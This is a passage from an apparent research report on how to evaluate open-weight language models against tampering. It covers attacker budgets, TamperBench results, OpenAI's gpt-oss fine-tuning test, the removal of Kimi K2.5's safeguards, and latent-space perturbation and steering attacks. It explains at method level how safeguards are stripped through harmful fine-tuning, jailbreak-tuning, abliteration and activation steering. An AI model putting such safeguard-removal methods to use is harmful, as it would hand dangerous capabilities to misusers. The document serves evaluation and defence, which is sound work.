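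Nagaraj and Lee describe it as the scenario with the most harm per unit of cost, but that rule would instead select the brief run. Harm per dollar is the right measure for an attacker who can repeat a cheap attack many times, such as sending fraudulent emails. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards only has to do it once, so harm minus cost fits tampering better.

The formula also needs harm and cost in the same unit, and nobody has a credible dollar value for help with a biological weapon. Nagaraj and Lee offer a version that avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a dollar value for harm. The evaluator sets a maximum cost, δ, and looks for the most harmful scenario that costs no more than δ. Evaluators already do this when they fix an attack budget and search for the strongest attack within it, though they still have to justify the budget.

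Later in the paper, Nagaraj and Lee derive the penalty from an attacker's choices. They assume that the attacker's cost is proportional to relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This assumption makes an exact result possible, but it also makes the penalty depend on a statistical distance again. Real attackers pay for computing, data and skilled labour, and there is no reason to expect those costs to track relative entropy.

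### A moderate push on everything

Nagaraj and Lee tested several scenarios in a simulation of AI agents that serve a company's customers. They ran 500,000 sessions, each with 12 steps at which an agent could do something harmful. The company had limits on financial loss, exposed data, rule breaches and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. The company's safeguards kept harm within all these limits under the baseline attacker.

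They then made the attacker more dangerous in one respect at a time. Raising the chance of harm at each step by 50% broke almost every limit. Doubling the frequency of attacks broke the limits on financial loss and catastrophe, while widening the reach of a harmful action broke only the financial limit. Making attacks more likely to coincide broke none. Finally, they worsened all the factors moderately at once, and harm rose to between 1.5 and 2.3 times each limit.

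The paper concludes that the realistic danger is a broad, coordinated campaign rather than one spectacular move. Its parameters are explicitly illustrative, so the figures of 1.5 and 2.3 don't describe any real system. The simulation also compares the harm from each scenario but not the resources each would require. Tampering with everything will do more damage than tampering with one thing by the same amount, and the conclusion about harm per unit of effort depends on an attacker having the resources for a broad campaign.

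A tampering attack that combines methods, such as a short fine-tuning run, some pruning and a jailbreak prompt, is plausible because each method takes few resources and an attacker with the weights can use all three. An evaluator who tests the methods separately could pass a model that fails when they are combined.

### Unknown costs and attackers who don't economise

An evaluator can count the computing hours a fine-tuning attack uses, but it is harder to estimate how long an outsider would need to collect the data or find settings that work. Nagaraj and Lee call the attacker's capability the most important and least settled input to their analysis.

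Discovering an attack also takes far more effort than repeating it. A research team might spend months finding a way past a defence, but once it publishes the method, others can follow it in an afternoon. If someone posts the altered model, everyone else only has to download it. An evaluator who reports only the effort the first success took will make the attack seem less plausible than it soon becomes.

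AI is also reducing the labour involved. The Bank for International Settlements estimates that a cyberattack run by one of the cheaper AI models can cost as little as $50 to $100, and notes that falling costs let less sophisticated people mount attacks. Fine-tuning a model is a different task from hacking, but it also consists largely of writing code, running it and fixing what fails.

Some attackers care little about cost. Nagaraj and Lee therefore define several types of attacker, each with its own version of this calculation:

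attacker's payoff = λ × harm − cost − expected punishment

The weight λ is how much the attacker values causing harm. A thief has a low λ and fears punishment, whereas a state preparing for war may have a high λ and hardly fear punishment. The defender works out what each type of attacker would do and plans for the worst result.

A rare type of attacker can dominate that result. Suppose one attack in a hundred comes from someone who wants to do as much damage as possible and causes a catastrophe worse than anything a thief would do. The worst 1% of outcomes are then all catastrophes, so a supervisor who judges safety by their average gets the same answer however cautious the thieves are.

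A maximum budget deals with attackers who are indifferent to cost better than a cost penalty does. For these attackers the penalty would be zero, which would again leave the evaluator with a test that every model fails. A budget still limits the test because attackers willing to spend any sum don't have unlimited resources. A terrorist group, for example, may have only $50,000 and no engineers. States do have the resources, but a state that could spend tens of millions of dollars on altering a model could probably train a suitable one itself, so the tampered model would add less to what the state can already do.

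Yield also depends on how many people use the model. Nagaraj and Lee compare an attack on a model that many firms share with an attack on a single firm. Suppose that attacking the shared model costs $900,000, including the expected punishment, that attacking a single firm costs $100,000, and that the attacker values the damage to each firm at $10,000. Attacking a single firm then loses the attacker $90,000. Attacking the shared model loses less than that once more than 81 firms use it, and becomes profitable once more than 90 do, because the harm grows with the number of users and the cost doesn't. Tampering can work the same way when one altered copy reaches many people. A popular model with many guides and ready-made tools is a more plausible target than an obscure one with the same defences.

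### How other fields choose the attacker

Britain's financial regulators have tested banks with simulated cyberattacks since 2014 in a scheme named CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* applies the supervisors' phrase "severe but plausible" to cyberattacks. Banks should keep important services running in such scenarios, while payment systems and other shared infrastructure should do so in extreme but plausible ones.

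Each bank hires an accredited intelligence company to profile the bank's likely attackers and write scenarios based on them. The bank approves the scenarios, a testing company carries them out, and the regulator oversees the process. The Bank of England sees particular value in simulating insiders with high-level access, because this tests the controls inside the network rather than those at its edge. Giving testers a model's weights has a similar purpose when the developer otherwise keeps them private.

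The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires comparable tests at least every three years for banks and other financial firms that regulators select. The European Central Bank (2025) is the testing authority for the largest banks. The rules follow an older framework, TIBER-EU, under which a country may publish a general description of the threats to its financial sector.

Under the European Commission's *Article 10 Testing phase* (2025), an outside intelligence provider proposes scenarios that differ in their attackers and techniques. The bank's test leader selects at least three, and the authority must approve the threat report that contains them. At most one scenario may be based on a forward-looking, possibly fictional threat, so most of the test concerns attackers for whom there is current evidence.

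Nuclear regulators decide in advance what kinds of intruders and insiders a site's operators must be able to defend against. Governments set this standard, called the "design basis threat", using intelligence assessments. The published American version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but leaves out the number of attackers, which is secret.

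The design basis threat is an estimate of the worst plausible attack, but it also marks where the operator's duty ends and the government's begins, since a private guard force can't be expected to fight an army. The developer of an open-weight model has no similar backstop, because the government can't recall the weights either. The tested industry can also influence the choice of attacker. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office found that the regulator's staff had changed parts of a draft after hearing from the nuclear industry, which gave the appearance that they had considered what was feasible to defend against rather than the threat alone.

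Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, measures the effort that an attack requires. Laboratories assign points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment needed, and the total is the "attack potential". A total below 10 is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. A government, a group of customers or the manufacturer writes the product's security requirements and chooses the level it must withstand. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a national body certifies the result.

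The standard's scoring illustrates how much access matters, although it wasn't written for tampering with AI models. The table scores two invented attacks. In one, a competent programmer spends a week fine-tuning a published model on rented computers. In the other, an expert spends three months stealing the weights from a company and then fine-tunes them.

| Factor | Published model | Stolen model |
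|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 10 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 7 |
| Access | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 (basic) | 37 (beyond high) |

Publishing the weights reduces two of the factors to zero, so a defence could raise the published model's score only by making the attack take longer or require more expertise or equipment. Adding the points assumes that attackers can trade one resource for another, and the total can hide that an attack needs one rare expert, so an evaluator should report the separate factors along with the total.

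### What AI guidance asks evaluators to simulate

Guidance for AI developers mostly describes how to think about attackers and leaves the choice of scenario to the developer. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to make safeguards robust to adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. It also asks developers who test for dangerous capabilities to draw them out at least as well as realistic misusers could. The code gives no figures for the money, data or computing power those misusers would have.

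The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. It asks developers to profile the people who might misuse a model, including their motives, skills and resources, and to use those profiles when assessing risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* (2025) asks developers to state which attackers their safeguards should stop and what they assume about those attackers, and then to gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

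Stating the attacker openly is an improvement because outsiders can then dispute the choice, but the developer has an interest in choosing a weak attacker. Signatories to the EU code report on their models to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question the choice, but the code, unlike DORA, doesn't require approval of each attack scenario before testing. Under a comparable rule for AI, an independent body would propose the attackers and a public authority would approve them before the developer saw any results.

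### Attackers who come later

A developer who has published a model's weights cannot repair the copies already in circulation, so updating a test's list of attackers later would not protect them. Banks differ because they can repair their systems between tests, and a regulator can update the list every three years. A published model will face every attack invented while people still have a reason to use that model, so a test before release has to cover attackers better equipped than today's.

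The size of the allowance depends on how fast attacks become cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in AI improves about sixfold a year. If the cost of tampering fell at the same rate, an attack would cost 1/216 of its present price after three years (6 × 6 × 6 = 216). An attacker with $100,000 could then afford an attack that costs $21.6 million today. A developer who spends $100,000 on testing now would cover only attackers with up to about $460 three years from now.

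The rate Ho and colleagues estimate may not apply to fine-tuning. It concerns how efficiently developers can produce capable models, and much of that progress comes from better designs and training methods for new ones. An attacker who fine-tunes a published model keeps its old design and only needs to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning is also often so cheap that computing isn't the main obstacle, and better algorithms don't automatically provide missing data or skill. If costs only halved each year, $100,000 in three years would buy what costs $800,000 now.

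Costs could also fall much faster than sixfold. A published shortcut or an altered copy can remove most of the expense in a day, which a smooth annual rate doesn't capture. An evaluator can allow for this by testing at several multiples of the current budget and reporting how the result changes.

The allowance can end once newer open models offer more help with the same harmful task and have safeguards that are no harder to remove, because attackers then have little reason to spend money on the old one. People may keep using a model for harmless work long after criminals have switched to another, so its popularity isn't a reliable sign of whether attackers still want it. The developer has to compare what the tampered model could still do with what the alternatives would offer, and has to do so before release, when the later models don't yet exist.

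## How to measure the severity of a tampering scenario

When researchers call a tampering attack strong, they may mean that the attacker had deep access to the model or used a lot of resources, or that the model became much more harmful. In a tampering test, "severe" should refer only to how much more harmful the model becomes. Access and resources are often bad proxies for severity, though they are easier to specify in advance.

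### Access, resources and harm

TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, includes an attack that perturbs a model's embeddings while the model runs. The attacker needs a copy of the model, and one run took 7 to 8 times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. But in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack raised harmfulness comparatively little. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised it far more and needs only the kind of access that some companies sell.

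The comparison is a little unfair to the embedding attack. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack but only one set of published settings for the embedding attack, because each embedding run took so much computing. Better settings for the embedding attack might have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning also had more computing in total, since 40 fine-tuning runs use five to six times as much as one embedding run.

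The same access can also affect some behaviours more than others. The LessWrong post *white box attacks on the best open weight model* reports altering the activations of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This worked extremely well for removing bias towards the Chinese Communist Party but significantly less well for removing refusals. The search for the right change used only fairly low-effort methods, so a more determined attacker might have done better.

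The amount of training an attack uses is no more reliable as a measure of severity. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines defences designed to withstand fine-tuning, including TAR, and reports that simple attacks get past them. One of these attacks, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. It involves no training, so an evaluator who measured attacks in training steps would record its strength as zero.

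### How TamperBench measures harm

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. They used nine attacks: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning and the embedding attack.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program made 40 attempts with different settings, using the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones. The settings included the number of training steps and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. After each attempt, Hossain and colleagues measured two things:

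- They scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with a test named StrongREJECT. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is.
- They tested the model's general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects.

They then discarded every attempt that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value and reported the highest harmfulness score among the rest. The table shows these harmfulness scores averaged over the 21 models for each of the six harmful fine-tuning attacks. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the existing ones, and jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak phrase in the training examples.

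| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor phrase | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style instructions | 0.76 |

For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better in a preliminary test with only 64 harmful examples and 30 tuning attempts. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93.

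The six averages are close together, so which kind of harmful fine-tuning an evaluator picks matters less than whether they tune it properly. But the competing-objectives attack was the worst for only 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven.

A model's final score includes any harmfulness it had before the attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct ended with one of the highest scores, 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering, so the attack added 0.26. Evaluators therefore need to report the score before the attack as well.

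A low score can also reflect weak answers rather than resistance to tampering. Across the harmful attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, but they refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. The small model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

The scores also depend on the grader. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the harmful attacks. A smaller judge, trained to imitate such ratings, gave it 0.76, and Qwen3-4B's average dropped from 0.76 to 0.62. Most comparisons between models came out the same with either judge, but with a pass mark of 0.7, Qwen3-4B would have passed under only one of them.

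### Keeping the tampered model useful

The 10% limit on lost ability is TamperBench's utility constraint, and the results for Qwen3-8B show why it is needed. The original model answered 59% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so an attack counted only if the model still got about 53%. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and picked the most harmful result of fine-tuning all the weights, accuracy fell to 18%. Guessing would get 10%, since each question has ten possible answers. The tampered model would comply with a request for help with a weapon, but its answers would probably be useless.

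Without the constraint, the search selects attacks that wreck the model as the most severe. Even raising the limit from 10% to 20% increased the harmfulness scores, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen models.

How strict the limit should be depends on the harm in question. Someone who wants a model to write abusive messages doesn't need it to answer science questions well, and Hossain and colleagues accept that a successful attack need not always preserve ability. The choice of test also matters. When tampering reduced a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, didn't rise or fall with MMLU-Pro scores. An evaluator worried about biological weapons should therefore use a biology test to set the limit.

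An attempt near the limit may pass or fail by chance. With 560 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 / 560), and the limit for a model at 45% is a drop of only 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after tampering removes some of this error. But the program makes 40 attempts, and a few may stay within the limit by chance, so it would be worth retesting the winning attempt on new questions.

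The constraint limits how far an attack may lower the defended model's own score, so it can become almost meaningless if the defence has already damaged the model. The published TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader still gave it only 24%. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left Llama models at 7% to 9%, no better than guessing, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. A fair report would also compare the tampered model with the original, undefended one.

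### The parts of an attack budget

A claim that a model resists tampering is incomplete until it specifies the attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) formalises this for fine-tuning. An attack protocol fixes which weights the attacker may train, the training algorithm, the step-size rule and any random choice of data. A guarantee is relative to a threshold for success and a set of protocols. The defence must withstand every protocol in the set, and the guarantee does not cover attacks outside it.

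The definition covers the technical settings but not the resources an outsider would need to find them. An attack budget has to include both.

The number of examples is the easiest part to report, but it can matter little. Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 examples in their main tests. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they increased the number of harmful examples almost fiftyfold, from 64 to 3,000, and the best harmfulness scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The number alone doesn't describe the data, because the content of the examples can also have a large effect on how well an attack works, according to Casper and colleagues.

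The share of harmful examples an attacker can use depends on whether anyone inspects the training data. An attacker with the weights can train on harmful examples alone, but a customer of a fine-tuning service has to hide them among harmless ones. Earlier research on jailbreak-tuning therefore mixed in 2% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues used 100% in their main tests because nobody inspects the data used to fine-tune an open-weight model.

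Published tests usually report the number of training steps, but the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and on how many examples each step uses, which was 16 in TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues allowed between 16 and 1,024 steps and varied the learning rate a thousandfold. Other researchers measure tokens, compute or effort instead, and Casper and colleagues list the lack of a common measure as one reason results are hard to compare.

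Tuning attempts are easy to overlook. An evaluator who reports the best of 40 attempts as one attack of 1,024 steps understates the effort the attack took. The attacker also needs a way to score each attempt. But an evaluator who tries only one learning rate may conclude that a defence works when the attack was just badly set up. Hossain and colleagues report the number of attempts and the range of settings, which lets others judge how thorough the search was.

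They don't convert any of this into dollars or hours of skilled work. Computing would be easy to convert, and the total would probably be small, since Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are less sure about data, because nobody knows how hard it is for an attacker to obtain suitable examples. Expertise is even harder to measure, especially when a single command runs the attack, as in TamperBench.

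### One defence against two attacks

TamperBench's most useful comparison for choosing a scenario tests the same defences under different attack budgets. In the main tests, almost no defence reduced harmfulness much. Because several of the defences were designed with a weaker attacker in mind, Hossain and colleagues also built a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. At 16 examples per step, this attack would train the model on about 20 harmful examples. The full attack could use up to 800 times as many, counting repeats.

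They tested two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, on three models. Booster trains the model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect. For each model, they found the best settings for the weak attack, then searched for the defence settings that best withstood it. They then tuned both the weak and the full attack from scratch against the improved defence.

| Defence and model | Weak attack, before tuning the defence | Weak attack, after tuning | Full attack |
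|---|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| TAR variant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

Booster's two results on Qwen3-8B are both correct, but they answer questions about different attackers.

The full attack is the right scenario for a developer about to publish the weights. An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to hide anything, and would save at most a few dollars by stopping at 64 steps. The developer should plan as if Booster's protection won't last.

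A company that keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning has more reason to care about the weak attack. It can limit the length of training and inspect the data, so an attacker has to keep the harmful share low. A score of 0.07 against that attacker is valuable, but it depends on the company enforcing both limits. A customer who could return for more runs or open several accounts would soon have a larger budget than the test assumed. The company would also need to check the defence on other models and against other attacks, because 0.07 was the best result in the comparison and the searchers had tuned the defence against this attack.

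Researchers who want to improve defences also need the weak attack, because it reveals clear differences between configurations. Under the full attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82, which makes it very hard to tell a promising idea from a bad one. The danger is that someone later cites a weak-attack score in an announcement for an open-weight model without stating the attack budget.

The two attacks don't show where between 64 and 1,024 steps Booster stops working. They also don't show whether the number of steps or the share of harmful data makes the difference, because Hossain and colleagues changed both at once.

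### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Another way to set a budget is to describe an attacker and give the evaluators the resources that attacker would have. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars for computing. They also assumed that this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which sets a sensible upper limit on the budget.

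The evaluators fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. First they rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it to answer specialist biology questions using a web browser, and they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

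The attack was therefore about as severe as an attack can be by the measure TamperBench uses. Wallace and colleagues instead measured whether the tampered model let people do anything dangerous that they couldn't already do with other models. OpenAI calls its threshold for this High capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

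Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's performance in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model.

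The training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general problems such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

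The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High capability in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The test was more limited than its dollar budget suggests. Wallace and colleagues had plenty of computing but describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown software flaws, for instance. They gave the model simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Spending more on computing wouldn't automatically fix these limits, so a real attacker with less computing and better data might have achieved more. The evaluation budget also seems to matter, since later work by the UK AI Security Institute, cited in *Toward a Threat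 Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), found higher success rates on hacking tasks with larger budgets.

The comparison with rival open-weight models errs in the other direction. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model and tested the rivals largely as released, which understates what an attacker could do with the rivals. This makes the claim that gpt-oss added little new risk more convincing, but it doesn't support the claim about the absolute level of danger. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

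Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) criticises OpenAI for releasing the gpt-oss models with no tamper-resistant safeguards. OpenAI's own results are consistent with this, since its evaluators removed the refusals with only mild adjustments to the training settings. The case for release therefore depended on what the model was unable to do, and would fail for a more capable model with the same safeguards.

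The test is also difficult for anyone else to repeat. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of the training and kept the altered model private to avoid giving attackers instructions. That was reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust a developer's account of how hard it tried to break its own product.

### Tests of models released in 2026

In April 2026, outside researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5 after its release. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that they found its abilities in areas such as biology and hacking similar to those of the closed models GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer dangerous requests. One tester then fine-tuned the model in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing. *Kimi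 K2.5*, a summary of the evaluation, reports that refusals fell from 100% to 5% while the model kept its core abilities.

This budget is unusually informative because it includes a person's time, though ten hours of work for an experienced tester may be weeks of work for a beginner. OpenAI's budget of at least $1 million is at least 2,000 times as large, and the resulting refusal rate was nearly 0% instead of 5%, on a different model. An evaluator who only wants to know whether refusals survive tampering doesn't need millions of dollars. The extra money is for finding out how capable the tampered model can become.

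In October 2026, Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters, much larger than gpt-oss. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received additional safety training because its weights are open, that its safeguards were strong in tests, and that the results met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement refers readers to the model card for details and doesn't mention testing a version fine-tuned to be harmful, although it encourages developers to fine-tune the model for their own purposes. A model can have strong safeguards at release and weak ones after an afternoon of training, as Kimi's fall from 100% to 5% shows.

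Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers will be tempted to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. A minimum tampering budget for testing open-weight releases would reduce that temptation. Based on the evidence from Kimi K2.5, a few hundred dollars and a few days of skilled work would be a low minimum, and any developer able to train such a model could afford it.

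### Accidental tampering

The least severe kind of tampering is fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose and weakening its safeguards by accident. This is probably also the most common kind, because so many people adapt models for ordinary work. Deliberate removal of safeguards isn't rare either. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them.

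Hossain and colleagues simulated accidents by fine-tuning models on 1,350 passages from books. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the harmful attacks. Both used the same number of examples and the same range of settings, so the difference came from the content of the data. A real company might therefore train on far more text and spend far more on computing than any attacker, yet do less damage.

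Even 0.35 probably reflects an unlucky accident rather than a typical one. The search program looked for the most harmful settings in the harmless case too, and kept the worst of 40 attempts that passed the utility constraint. Real customers choose settings that suit their task and have no reason to seek harmful ones. To estimate the severity of an ordinary accident, an evaluator could fine-tune the model many times with the data and settings that customers actually use, and report the average alongside the worst few results. This would fit Tse and colleagues' advice that developers of open-weight models should consider a whole distribution of altered versions.

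Accidents are worth testing separately because a defence can help with them and still fail against attackers. The defence CRL reduced the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after harmful fine-tuning the average was 0.85 with or without it. An evaluator who ran only the harmful attacks would miss a benefit that a developer might still want if its customers mostly fine-tune models for innocent purposes.

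## What latent-space perturbations are and how realistic they are

Latent-space perturbations change a model's activations but not its weights. Evaluators use them mainly as a proxy for prompts that nobody has tried. Critics object that outsiders rarely have access to a model's activations, that no prompt could produce the perturbed activations, and that the harmful answer may come from the perturbation itself rather than from information already in the model.

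### Finding the worst perturbation

Let *h* be a model's activations at one layer. For each token of the prompt, *h* contains a list of *d* numbers, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model *d* is 4,096. The evaluator adds a perturbation δ of the same shape and lets the remaining layers run on *h* + δ. The evaluator also needs a harm score *J*, such as how likely the model is to give a particular harmful reply. The attack is the δ that solves

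max over δ of *J*(*h* + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ε is the size limit.

A computer finds an approximate answer in steps. At each step it calculates the direction in which *J* rises fastest, moves δ slightly that way, and shortens δ if it is longer than ε. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a search with 16 such steps and ε = 6, applied to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16 and 24. The search was part of latent adversarial training, a defence in which the developer repeatedly looks for a harmful perturbation and adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely despite it.

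Perturbing the input embeddings is the same operation applied before the first layer. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) left the request's embeddings unchanged and appended extra ones. They optimised these without a size limit because they wanted to see the model's worst behaviour.

Steering is simpler because it doesn't involve searching for the worst direction. Experimenters usually average the activations over two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. They then multiply the resulting vector by a strength they choose and add it at every token. Unlike all of these methods, fine-tuning changes the weights.

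### Why small perturbations can be powerful

For a small δ, the harm score changes almost linearly:

*J*(*h* + δ) ≈ *J*(*h*) + *g* · δ

The gradient *g* lists how fast *J* changes with each activation. The product *g* · δ equals ‖*g*‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between *g* and δ. It is largest when δ points in the same direction as *g*, so the worst perturbation of length ε raises the score by ε‖*g*‖.

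A perturbation in a random direction usually moves the score much less. The squared cosines of the angles between a direction and *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the direction is random, no axis is special, so each squared cosine averages 1/*d* and a typical cosine is about 1/√*d*. A random perturbation of length ε therefore typically moves the score by ε‖*g*‖/√*d*, lowering it half the time. With 4,096 dimensions, √*d* is 64, so the worst direction is 64 times as effective as a typical random one. An evaluator who tests a model only with small random noise learns very little about what an attacker who can calculate the gradient could do.

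In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested perturbations in random and gradient-based directions on 100 harmful requests. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random directions succeeded on 41% of requests and gradient-based ones on 82%. When they tried every layer and counted success at any of them, random directions reached 96%.

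Random directions did so well because the perturbations were large. Gu and colleagues rescaled each one to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activations, which makes it exactly as long as the activations, although they call the perturbations small. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to *h*, so adding one of that length turns the activations by roughly 45 degrees. The linear approximation can't be relied on at that size, so the 64-fold gap need not hold.

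### Who could apply one

Attackers without access to the weights can normally supply only text. *SecPO* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker when it trains models to ignore malicious instructions.

Fort (2023), however, points out in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* that some models turn an image into embeddings and insert them among the text embeddings, and that some retrieval systems insert encoded documents the same way. Anyone who supplies the image or controls the retrieval system can then influence the activations without going through tokens. An attacker who supplies an image still has less control than one with access to the weights, because they can only produce embeddings that some image maps to.

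### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always puts a model into a state that no prompt could have caused. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts are countable, and each produces one point in a continuous space of activations. If a steering vector shifts one of those points, the new point will, with probability 1, match none of the others. The proof covers random vectors and the usual kind, computed as the difference between two average activations. If someone picks a vector that makes one token's activations match those from another prompt, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

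They also looked for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. The nearest tokens mostly reproduced the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as it normally would.

This result rules out only exact matches. A change in the tenth decimal place would also produce a state that no prompt can reach, and the model would behave exactly as before. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come. An evaluator mostly cares whether a prompt can cause the same behaviour, and a prompt may do so through quite different activations. In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of compliance in front of a harmful request. With 32 or more, the model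 often complied, even though its activations had moved further from the steered ones.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also found that popular steering methods don't reproduce how a prompt changes the activations. Varying the steering strength by token came closer, so part of the mismatch comes from applying the same strength to every token.

Sometimes the behaviour differs too. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their replies with a single compliant word, which requires no access to activations. This raised the attack success rate against Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 4% to 93%, while steering reached 99%. Against a version defended by latent adversarial training, the forced word never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. An evaluator who used the 91% to estimate the risk from prompts would have greatly overestimated the success of this attack. But this was only one attack,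 and a better one might have broken the defended model too.

### When perturbations include every prompt

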